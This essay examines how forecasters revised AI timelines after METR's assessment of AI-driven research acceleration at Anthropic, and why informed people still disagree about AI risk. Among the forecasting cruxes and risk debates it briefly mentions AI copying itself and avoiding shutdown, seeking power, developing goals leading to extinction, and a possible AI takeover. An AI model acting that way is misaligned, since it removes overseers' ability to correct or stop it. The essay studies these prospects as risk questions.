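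Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They based this judgment on more than the benchmark scores. METR had the right to disclose whether its findings depended on redacted material, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

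### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October. If the total speed-up was 1.9 times the old pace, AI alone would account for a speed-up of about 1.7 times, since 80% of the 0.9 increase is about 0.7. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but thought other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share. One researcher there said hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up. Another said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they tried far more ideas.

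Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted assessment, says the speed-up for individual researchers must be much larger than 1.7. Capabilities grow through extra training compute and better methods. If each normally supplies half the growth, and compute keeps growing as before, methods must improve three times as fast to double the overall rate. If methods supply two-thirds, they must improve two and a half times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

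Better methods in turn require both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so that research output is the square root of their product. Without more computing power, speeding up research 2 to 3 times would then take 4 to 9 times as much labor. Easy ideas also run out faster, which raises Cotra's estimate of the labor needed to about 10 times. Anthropic's staff had estimated their own speed-up at about 12 times in informal emoji polls.

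The match is less impressive than it looks. If labor accounted for two-thirds of research output instead of half, the required increase would be about 3 to 5 times, before allowing for new ideas becoming harder to find. METR also treated the polls as very loose evidence, and developers in its 2025 trial had thought AI sped them up when it slowed them down.

Output figures are also hard to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. A commenter discussing an analysis by Thomas Kwa of METR points out that if other duties took half of the engineers' time and AI could not speed those up, they could at most double their output of useful code. An eightfold increase therefore suggests either that AI also helps with the other duties or that much of the extra code is not very useful.

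METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human involvement. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that this might change soon. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR also saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. If the speed-up were about to hit a limit, it would justify a much smaller revision to timelines.

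### What Anthropic had said in August

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, compares Anthropic's public risk report from August with a private version and other internal data. METR agreed that Anthropic's models as of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. It also concluded that the public report understated how much progress had accelerated.

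According to Brinsa, Anthropic said in the public version that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

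A speed-up of 1.97 is compatible with both "not yet by a factor of 2" and "roughly two", but the two phrases would have affected readers' beliefs differently. Someone who expected a speed-up of 1.3 could keep that estimate after reading the first phrase, but would have learned from the second that it was probably wrong.

In a May review, METR (2026) had also concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR found problems with the sample size and framing of the staff survey that Anthropic relied on, and said the argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI could fully automate research. By November, METR's evidence suggested that such acceleration was happening.

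### Who revised in November

Five days after the assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced much shorter timelines in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Even under their most aggressive model forecast, Kokotajlo's from August, an AI-driven speed-up of at least 1.7 by November had less than a 4% chance. The group now focused on when a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than employ the best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo had previously given even odds of reaching this point before 2029. All of them now think it will probably come in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down, and they give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

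This was a large change for Lifland, whose August forecast for automated coding was a 10% chance by June 2027 and 50% by January 2030. That suggests roughly 20% by the end of 2027, and a superhuman researcher should come no earlier than an automated coder. Moving from 20% to just over 50% is a squared change of about 0.09. A rational forecaster who starts at 20% should expect squared changes totaling 0.16 before the question resolves, so this revision alone accounted for more than half of that. Such a forecaster can still have up to a 40% chance of reaching 50% at some point, so even a jump this large is compatible with good judgment.

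All three 2026 revisions brought the dates forward, which might suggest that the group keeps moving too little, but the second and third would match the first a quarter of the time by chance. The pattern also doesn't extend to the previous revision, which moved the dates later on the assumption that AI would speed up research less before it could fully automate coding. METR's assessment directly contradicts that assumption.

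A harder problem is how to combine the 4% with METR's estimate. A 4% chance is odds of 1 to 24, so raising it to even odds takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 24. METR's assessment can hardly be that strong, since METR would not be surprised by 1.3 and might well have reached the same estimate if the true figure were 1.4. A forecaster who trusted the August model would therefore have settled on a speed-up below 1.7. Lifland and colleagues instead concluded that the model had been wrong, and began to look for the reason without finding a clear answer. Such doubt is reasonable for a model with a short record, but it also applies to any dates the model now produces.

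Keeping only the model's scenarios with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November gave a median date of February 2027 for a superhuman researcher. Also requiring a 1.2-fold speed-up in May made the date later, because it implied slower growth. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Some of these use Anthropic's staff surveys or its estimates of how much research it has automated, so their rough agreement partly reflects a shared source.

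The August formula helps explain the size of the revision. If Cotra is right that researchers now work about ten times faster, and the same holds for programmers, the wait falls from 21 months to about five, even with Kokotajlo's doubling time and threshold unchanged.

Other people also revised their views. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, predicted very rapid progress soon, with a possible AI takeover within six to twelve months, and called for a pause. The statistician Olle Häggström was struck most by how much of its research Anthropic said it had automated within a year. In *Crunch time is now more than ever* (2026), he concludes that AI able to build its own successors seems much nearer than people had believed.

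These reactions should not count as separate pieces of evidence. If METR's estimate is wrong, everyone who relied on it is wrong for the same reason. An outsider who updates their beliefs on the assessment, and then again on each expert it persuaded, counts the same evidence repeatedly. Christiano may have reasoned independently about what acceleration leads to, but his views don't confirm that the acceleration is real.

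### Should people have moved earlier?

Mowshowitz changed his beliefs only slightly in response to METR's assessment of Anthropic from the inside. He thinks that most people who made major changes should have done so months earlier, since Anthropic had long said that AI was speeding up its research. Six weeks before the assessment, Anthropic had estimated in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 that the speed-up was a factor of at least 1.5. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

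Carlsmith's argument implies that anyone who could foresee that the assessment would confirm Anthropic's statements should have believed them already. But confirmation was not certain, and a company's word is weaker evidence than an outside review. Suppose someone gave a large speed-up a 30% chance, and thought Anthropic would announce one with 90% probability if it were real and 60% if it were not. The announcement has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and raises the probability only to 39%. If METR would report such a speed-up with 80% probability if it were real and 20% if it were not, its report has a ratio of 4 and raises the probability from 39% to 72%. Someone could therefore be right to update a little in the summer and much more in November.

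That defense does not apply to everyone. The same person, at 39%, should have put the chance that METR would report a large speed-up at about 43%, so the report should not have astonished them. People who had given such a report only a few percent either had a good reason to discount what Anthropic said or had given it too little attention.

METR's staff were also surprised, according to Mowshowitz. Fifteen months before the assessment, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a METR pilot study, described AI that could match human researchers on difficult months-long projects as possible "in under a decade". A finding that surprises the researchers who produced it is somewhat more credible, because wishful reading of the data would have pushed them toward the result they expected.

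### Reasons for staying put

Mowshowitz acknowledges that many people remain skeptical, and doubts that the new consensus among forecasters correctly judges the size of the change. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people now treat superintelligence that year as the default expectation.

One reason not to change one's beliefs is that METR's finding concerns well-specified tasks, which a computer or a language model can grade. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that progress on several measures clearly accelerated around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, but warned that it might not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are hard to verify. Someone who already believed that AI improves quickly on checkable tasks and slowly on everything else can accept the 1.9 figure without changing their view of office work.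 Ramez Naam's comparison of benchmarks with companies' internal tasks supports that position, because the gap between the two seemed to be widening.

This reason is weaker for AI research itself. Much of the work of building models is running experiments with measurable results, so progress on checkable tasks could speed up research even if AI remained poor at everything else. Brinsa's objection is more relevant here. A researcher can set up an experiment in an afternoon but still has to wait for the training run, and ten quick experiments may produce nothing useful. Even after a clean result, someone still has to decide what to try next. If AI helps little with that decision, making it will take up a larger share of the work as everything else gets faster.

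Another objection is that one company does not represent the whole field. How much this matters depends on the question. The fastest company is the relevant one for predicting when some company will first automate its research, and an average that included slower companies would be misleading. The 1.4 figure is probably a better guide to how fast the whole industry advances or how fast the public gets better models. With 80% of that speed-up due to AI, the AI-driven speed-up is about 1.3, the top of the range Greenblatt had expected.

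The last reason is that outsiders cannot check the evidence. This justifies a smaller revision than complete evidence would, but it justifies no revision only if METR would have been equally likely to publish its conclusion whether or not it was true.

### What hidden evidence does to outsiders

METR dated each model from the day most of Anthropic's staff could use it, which put released and unreleased models on a single timeline. Outsiders usually learn about a model when a company releases it, sometimes months after employees started using it.

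A constant delay makes the public record out of date but does not change the growth rate it shows. With a six-month delay, outsiders see time horizons that are too short by a factor of 1.8 if horizons double every seven months, and by 2.8 if they double every four. The knowledge gap therefore grows when progress accelerates, even if companies are no more secretive than before.

A changing delay is worse than a constant one because it distorts the trend. Suppose the delay grows from two months to eight over a year. The public sees only six months of progress in those 12 months, so the pace appears to halve even though the company's progress hasn't slowed. Shortening the delay by the same amount would make progress appear to surge. So if companies are holding back more of their best models, a steady public trend is weak evidence against acceleration.

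Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, adds that companies can run their models with about 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users can. Public tests of a released model may therefore understate what the same model can do for its developer, even without any delay in release.

When companies rarely disclose evidence, beliefs change in jumps. Ten small pieces of evidence spread over a year can shift a forecaster's beliefs as much as one large report, but the report shifts everyone's beliefs in the same week. The sudden rush of revisions may look like panic or fashion when it happened only because companies had disclosed little for a long time.

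METR's estimate gives some indication of what the redacted evidence shows. The published analyses run from 1.1 to 2.9, while METR, which also saw the redacted evidence, would be unsurprised by anything from 1.3 to 3. The ranges don't measure quite the same thing, but the redacted evidence evidently did not persuade METR that the low published estimates were right. Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information could accelerate other developers. That would make sense if its staff had found methods that work, but it would also be a convenient reason to hide unflattering data. METR saw the material and listed what kinds were missing, which limits how misleading the redactions could be. However, it did not endorse Anthropic's reason and said readers must rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that the redactions made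 the work harder to check.

### How far to defer to people with access

How much a reader defers to someone else's estimate should depend on how well that person can observe the facts, how honestly they report them, and how good the reader's own earlier estimate was. Suppose a reader had expected a speed-up of 1.2, with a reasonable range of 0.9 to 1.6. If that range and METR's range of 1.3 to 3 are equally likely to contain the truth, the standard way to combine them gives METR about a third of the weight, because its range is wider on a logarithmic scale, and the combined estimate is about 1.4. A reader who had no firm view beforehand should move to about 2.

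Most outsiders are probably closer to the second reader than they think. Justifying a range as narrow as 0.9 to 1.6 requires good evidence about what happens inside AI companies, and the public had very little before November.

METR's honesty is easier to judge than its data. It took no money, kept control of its conclusions and had criticized Anthropic's reports before. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. METR notes that it could lose access to companies if it criticizes redactions. That gives it a motive to stay on good terms with Anthropic, though it is unclear whether a higher or a lower estimate would have helped. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and investors like rapid progress, but its chief executive had called in September for the industry to slow down.

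Kokotajlo and colleagues give a little weight to predictions by AI company employees that coding will be automated by 2029. They reason that if nobody at the companies expected this, that would be a good reason to doubt it would happen, so the fact that some do expect it must count slightly in its favor. They don't give the predictions more weight because many other researchers have longer timelines.

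Chan and Huamani report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also supports giving independent evaluators the same access as employees. An assessment at OpenAI, preferably by a different organization, would show whether the acceleration extends beyond Anthropic and whether other people who see internal data interpret it the same way. If it found a speed-up near 2, skeptics would have a much weaker case for attributing the acceleration to Anthropic's slow baseline. A figure near 1.2 would give the forecasters who moved their predictions to 2027 good reason to move them partway back.

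## Why informed people still disagree

METR's assessment of Anthropic changed many forecasts in November, but well-informed people still expect very different futures. Researchers who have put opposing forecasters in contact found that much of the disagreement is about what very capable AI would do to the world. Better measurements would gradually narrow the disagreement if it were only about how capable AI will become.

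### Four months of paid debate

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, superforecasters and experts had four months and a financial incentive to change each other's minds about threats to humanity. The two groups disagreed most about AI. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction (fewer than 5,000 survivors) by 2100, compared with about 3% for the experts, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active.

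Different expectations about near-term progress explain little of this gap. The forecasters who worried most about AI and those who worried least largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators. After the tournament, FRI asked the superforecasters to suppose that AGI would exist by 2070, and their median estimate of the chance of extinction rose only to 1%. That is still a third of the experts' figure, which would presumably also have risen under the same assumption. Later results haven't settled the disagreement either, because forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions was unrelated to their views of long-term risk.

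The deadlock has some mundane explanations. Participants had 59 questions to discuss, and the organizers asked each person to concentrate on at least 15. They debated in written threads, where one participant often waited more than a week for a reply. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster more worried about AI than most, found that many others suspected the recent progress was hype. McCluskey could not get them to look closely enough to see the reasons for disagreeing. The main success was with someone who didn't see how an AI could understand causality. McCluskey pointed to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematics of cause and effect, and the person began to think the problem might be solvable. But that person probably had several other doubts that never came up.

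### Eight weeks of looking for cruxes

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people and a single subject, AI risk. Its report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, describes an adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views work together to find out why they differ. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) published the study in a journal as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

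FRI chose 22 people because they disagreed strongly. The 11 skeptics were nine superforecasters and two experts on AI or related fields. The 11 concerned participants were all experts. FRI found them through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and through the wider effective altruism community, where worry about AI is common. The result therefore describes two contrasting groups and is weak evidence about experts in general. Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours reading, forecasting, writing and talking on video calls, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

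The Forecasting Research Institute asked both groups how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. It defined this as extinction, or a collapse in which the population stays below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion for at least a million years. The skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, but three of the six people who lowered their estimates credited the growing attention to AI from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is not a good explanation for their disagreement.

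Such stubbornness also occurs outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations said someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said no one's had, and 41% said it was complicated.

FRI also asked participants to look for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. Most of these questions had to be answerable by 2030. To score a crux, each participant estimates how likely the answer is to be yes, and how likely a catastrophe would be if it were yes and if it were no. In FRI's example, a concerned participant starts with a 25% estimate of catastrophe and gives a reassuring result a 20% chance. That result would lower the estimate to 6.2%, and its absence would raise it to 29.7%. Measured by the expected improvement in the logarithmic score, learning the answer is worth about 5%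 as much as learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. At least half of each group had a crux at least this informative.

Two people can both learn from the answer to a question without moving closer to agreement. Suppose a concerned participant gives a disputed outcome a 25% chance, and would move to 35% after an alarming discovery or to 15% without it. A skeptic gives the same outcome a 1% chance, and would move to 5.5% or 0.5%. The gap between them, now 24 percentage points, would grow to 29.5 after the discovery and shrink to 14.5 without it. The concerned participant thinks the discovery has a 50% chance of happening, and the skeptic thinks it has a 10% chance. Using the average of those two estimates, 30%, the expected gap is 19 points, so answering the question would, on average, close about a fifth of their disagreement.

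The expected gap narrows only because the two people expect different answers. A rational person's future estimate must on average equal the present one, so if both had given the discovery the same chance, the expected gap would have stayed at 24 points, unless a result could make them swap sides. This helps to explain the deadlock in the tournament, because people who agree about the next few years have few questions on which either side expects to be proved right by 2030.

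The best crux FRI found was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. For the median pair of one skeptic and one concerned participant, learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between their forecasts from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, a reduction of about 5%. Answering several such questions would narrow the gap further, but FRI did not ask how strongly the answers were related, so nobody can add up their effects.

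### What remained in dispute

Both groups expected very capable AI. The skeptics gave a median probability of 90% that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. But when FRI asked by what year AI would displace humans as the main force deciding the future, the skeptics' median answer was 2450 and the concerned group's was 2045.

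Part of that 405-year difference comes from disagreement about capabilities, specifically how long AI would take to get from doing most economically useful thinking to being far better than people at everything relevant. The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, and about two things no benchmark measures: how hard it would be even for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

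The groups' forecasts were much closer when they covered a longer period and a wider range of harms. The skeptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that within a thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the population or leave people with very low well-being. The skeptics spread that probability over the centuries, while the concerned group placed most of theirs before 2100. Many skeptics also found their own forecasts of existential catastrophe worryingly high. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," though the skeptics' forecasts were far below the concerned group's.

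These estimates reflected different starting points. The skeptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. The concerned group began from the observation that many large animals died out when humans arrived, and was more willing to follow a theoretical argument to its conclusion. Both observations are true, but neither group could show that its own was the right precedent for AI.

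The groups also wanted different evidence. The questions that mattered most to the concerned participants were about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. The skeptics cared more about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. Evidence about progress in many AI capabilities, or about AI's near-term economic effects, would do little to change either group's views, so a new benchmark record is unlikely to end this argument.

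### Disagreement about progress and about its effects

Extinction is an extreme outcome, and 22 hand-picked people are a small sample. In a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked a similar question about the American economy. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work in AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average.

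Survey respondents, including economists and AI professionals, gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, then forecast the economy under each scenario. Economists gave an average probability of 14% to the rapid scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Their median forecast of annual economic growth for 2025–2029 was 2.5% overall and 3.3% if progress was rapid. For the late 2040s in the rapid scenario, economists forecast 3.5% annual growth and AI professionals forecast 5.3%.

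Two people can disagree about growth because they expect different progress or because they expect different effects from the same progress. The paper illustrates this with two invented forecasters. Forecaster A gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects growth of 8% if it happens and 2% otherwise. Forecaster B gives it a 10% chance and expects growth of 6% if it happens and 2.4% otherwise. On average, A expects growth of 4.4% and B about 2.8%, a gap of about 1.6 points. The two disagree mainly about how likely rapid progress is. If B accepted A's 40% but kept the same growth figures, B's average would rise to about 3.8%, closing about two-thirds of the gap. If B instead accepted A's growth figures but kept the 10%, B's average would fall to 2.6% and the gap would widen.

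Karger and colleagues did the same for everyone at once by dividing up the variance, the average squared distance of possible outcomes from their mean. (Slow and moderate progress count as one scenario here.)

| Source of the variance in growth forecasts | Forecasters A and B | Economists, 2025–2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 8% | 78.7% |
| Each person's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 78% | 4.9% |
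| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 3% | 16.1% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 11% | 0.3% |

Most of the variance in economists' forecasts comes from each economist's own stated uncertainty. The rest is disagreement between economists, and about 98% of it concerns the effects of a given level of AI progress. The split is nearly the same for growth in the late 2040s, where disagreement about effects accounts for 19.4% of the variance and disagreement about progress accounts for 0.3%. It is also similar among AI professionals.

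The economist Tom Cunningham had reached the opposite conclusion in 2025 after comparing published forecasts: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." Both findings can be right, for a reason visible in the formula behind the table's last row:

disagreement about progress = (difference in growth between scenarios)² × variance of the probabilities

The difference between scenarios is about 5.4 points for A and B, which gives 29 when squared, but only about one point for the economists. The economists can therefore disagree widely about the chance of rapid progress without disagreeing much about growth. If they had expected rapid progress to bring the 30% annual growth that some researchers have discussed, the same spread of probabilities would have counted several hundred times as much. The 0.3% partly reflects the economists' shared view that even rapid progress would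 change growth only modestly, which people who expect explosive growth reject.

A second survey supports the arithmetic. LEAP's panelists answered a shorter version of the questions in February 2026. The median economist among them gave rapid progress a 20% chance, compared with 10% in the main study, yet the overall growth forecast was the same 2.5%. The two samples differ, but a ten-point increase in the chance of a scenario that adds one percentage point to growth should raise the growth forecast by only 0.1 points anyway.

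The main weakness of the study is that the rapid scenario has no upper limit. One economist may imagine AI that barely meets the description and another a superintelligence, and the resulting difference in their forecasts would appear in the table as a disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues read the written explanations and think this mattered little, since people who departed from the scenario mostly assumed the same things, faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics. They also concede that the survey's prominent charts of past growth may have pulled the forecasts closer to past rates.

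The economists attributed their modest forecasts mostly to slow adoption, citing electrification, cars and personal computers as precedents. They also mentioned aging populations, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips.

### AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology

In April 2025, two groups of writers published complete accounts of the future that reflect these differences. In the scenario *AI 2027*, the turning point comes when AI automates AI research. In the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the world about as much as electricity or the internet did, and about as gradually.

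Narayanan and Kapoor think the main obstacles lie outside the laboratory. Companies have to learn where they can trust an AI system, rebuild their procedures around it and deal with its rare but serious errors. They also doubt that building larger models is enough to create strong AGI, the debate's term for AI that matches top humans at virtually everything and works faster and more cheaply. In their view, such ability depends on a system's environment as well as its design, so it has to develop through contact with the real world, which limits how fast it can grow. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. They think AI could eventually do most cognitive tasks, as machines now do most physical work, and that people would then spend more of their time controlling AI and deciding how to use it.

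At a two-day workshop in July 2025, people from both camps looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. That November they published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agree that AI is a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that nothing would be normal if strong AGI arrived within a decade. They think AI may match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, yet none of them would be very surprised if it still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. They also share several policy proposals, including requiring independent audits and not giving AI control of critical systems.

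What they disagree about is how to read the same observations.

| Observation | AI 2027's authors | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| AI reaches expert scores on benchmarks | Some benchmarks, such as RE-Bench, are important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research | Benchmarks represent real jobs poorly, so a top score doesn't mean AI can replace the worker |
| AI still fails at simple everyday tasks | Developers will probably fix this within ten years | It will probably take much longer |
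| AI companies automate parts of their research | Full automation would lead to an explosion of capabilities | Other limits, such as a lack of real-world data, would hold progress back |
| Earlier technologies took decades to spread | Advanced AI will not be slow to spread | Earlier technologies are the best guide |

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues against the claims that AI will diffuse slowly, that there are limits to the speed of progress, and that people could control advanced AI without solving alignment.

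The joint statement predicted that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. Whether that counts as independent scientific discovery depends on whether mathematics is a science and how independent the model was, but few people would make the same prediction today. The result gives less reason to prefer one position over the other, because both sides made the prediction. It somewhat favors AI 2027, which agreed "only barely" and already considered much earlier dates plausible.

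METR's finding that AI had sped up Anthropic's research also doesn't settle the disagreement. Both groups had expected that automating some parts of research would speed up the whole, though not dramatically, because the remaining parts would become the bottleneck. A doubling is perhaps a larger speedup than either group had in mind. Narayanan and Kapoor have written that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors. A reader of the joint statement asked about a case in between, where AI does 60–70% of research tasks but people still supply the ideas. This resembles what METR described at Anthropic, and each side can reconcile it with its own view.

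Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that it is hard to find a middle ground between the two worldviews, and hard to understand one while committed to the other.

### How two people can move apart on the same data

Robert Aumann, a mathematician and economist, proved that two people must reach the same conclusion if they start from the same prior beliefs, reason by Bayes' rule, and each knows the other's conclusion and that the other is rational. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* notes that the assumption of identical priors is doubtful in practice. The tournament's participants could read each other's forecasts for months and still disagreed, so if they were rational, they must have started from different beliefs or distrusted each other's reasoning.

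*Belief Polarization Is Not Always Irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) shows that the same evidence can push two people with different starting beliefs in opposite directions, even when both follow Bayes' rule. This can happen when the meaning of the evidence depends on another fact they disagree about.

Suppose Ana and Ben both give a 50% chance that AI will do most office work within ten years. They then learn that a new model has set a record on a benchmark. What this means depends on whether benchmark scores reflect ability at real work. If they do, a record is more likely in a world where AI is about to take over office work. If they don't, a record may suggest that companies have run out of general improvements and are training their models for the test. Ana and Ben agree on how likely the record was in each case:

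| | AI will do most office work within ten years | It won't |
|---|---|---|
| Scores reflect real work | 80% | 40% |
| Scores reflect training for the test | 30% | 60% |

Ana and Ben both start out 50% sure that AI will do most office work, but Ana is 90% sure that scores reflect real work, and Ben is only 10% sure. By Ana's estimate, the record had a 75% chance of happening if AI will do most office work (0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 30%) and a 42% chance if it won't. That gives a likelihood ratio of 1.8, which raises her 50% to 64%. Ben's estimates are 35% and 58%, which give a ratio of 0.6 and lower his 50% to 38%. Neither has made a mistake, but they are now 26 points apart.

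Evidence about whether benchmark scores reflect real work would bring Ana and Ben closer together, while another record score would push them further apart. Suppose a company publishes a careful test of its models on ordinary internal tasks, and the benchmark gains also appear there. If that result is nine times as likely when scores reflect real work as when they don't, Ben's estimate rises from 38% to 52%, while Ana's rises only from 64% to 66%. The difference between them shrinks from 26 percentage points to 14. This is a reason to value measurements of the gap between tests and real work, such as Naam's comparison, more than another benchmark score.

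Ben's position resembles that of Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect benchmarks to saturate and would learn little when they do. Ben goes further than they do by treating high scores as evidence against rapid progress.

### Telling honest disagreement from motivated reasoning

In motivated reasoning, the conclusion a person wants affects how they weigh the evidence. Suppose an AI system's score on a benchmark is published. One person already distrusted benchmarks before the score came out. A motivated skeptic might start to distrust them because the score was high, and a motivated enthusiast might notice the same flaws only if it was low. All three can make the same arguments, so an observer may not be able to tell from the arguments alone whose reasoning is motivated.

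*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal article on the 2022 tournament, leans towards explaining the disagreement as a form of motivated reasoning. It finds the lack of convergence puzzling if the participants were patient Bayesians, but less so if they looked for confirmation of their views when they faced less risk of being proved wrong. In support, it reports that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried other participants were.

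Both patterns are compatible with honest disagreement. People with very different assumptions should still give similar answers to near-term questions, because they can all see the same recent data. Their assumptions should matter more for questions about later dates. Someone may also overestimate other people's worry because most of the people they know are worried. In the tournament, 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

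A better test is to ask what a person would have concluded from the opposite result. If a record makes Ben less confident that AI will do most office work, its absence must make him more confident (using the numbers above, from 50% to 61%). A skeptic who attributes high scores to training for the benchmark and low scores to a plateau fails this test, as does an enthusiast who takes high scores as proof of progress and low ones as proof that the benchmark is broken. People should say what they would conclude from each result before it is known, since afterwards almost anyone can construct a consistent story.

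Researchers could also test for motivated reasoning with an experiment. They would describe the same evaluation of an AI model to everyone, randomly tell each person that the model did well or badly, and ask how good the method was. Some difference between the two groups would be reasonable, because a surprising result is a good reason to doubt the method. But if people had first stated how likely they thought each result was and how far they trusted the method, Bayes' rule would give the size of the reasonable difference, and anything beyond it would suggest motivated reasoning. Paying people for accuracy should also help, by reducing biases they can correct by trying harder without changing honest differences in starting beliefs. This works only for questions that can be settled soon enough to pay participants, which excludes whether humans will go extinct by 2100.

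Motivated reasoning may act earlier, when people decide what to read. A person can update correctly on every article and still end up badly wrong if they chose only articles they expected to like and forgot to allow for that choice. The experiment above would not detect this bias, so researchers would have to let people choose their own evidence and record what they picked.

In FRI's adversarial collaboration, one of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. FRI thinks this is more likely because a trusted colleague's change of mind suggests important new information than because people want to agree with their friends, though both may play a part. Someone seeking information should also take notice when a well-informed opponent changes position, which someone seeking agreement would ignore. The information seeker should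 also give less weight to ten friends if they all relied on the same report, while the other would give all ten full weight.

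## Belief and evidence in earlier debates about risky technologies

Psychologists and sociologists studied how people formed their views in earlier debates about nuclear power, missiles and gene splicing. For some of these debates, researchers can now compare the original fears and reassurances with decades of later evidence.

### Liking a technology and judging its risks

In surveys, the more beneficial people think a technology is, the safer they usually think it is. Yet among technologies in actual use, higher risk should go with higher benefit, if the two are related at all, because people usually ban or stop buying technologies that are both dangerous and useless. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, proposed that people judge both risk and benefit from a general good or bad feeling about the technology.

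Finucane and colleagues' first experiment used time pressure, on the theory that people in a hurry rely more on feelings. Fifty-four Australian students rated the risks and benefits of 23 items, such as cars and pesticides, and about half of them had only five seconds per rating. The average correlation between an item's risk and benefit ratings was −0.37 for the hurried students and −0.12 for the others. When the researchers calculated the correlation within each student's own ratings, the difference was smaller (−0.45 against −0.33) and only bordered on statistical significance.

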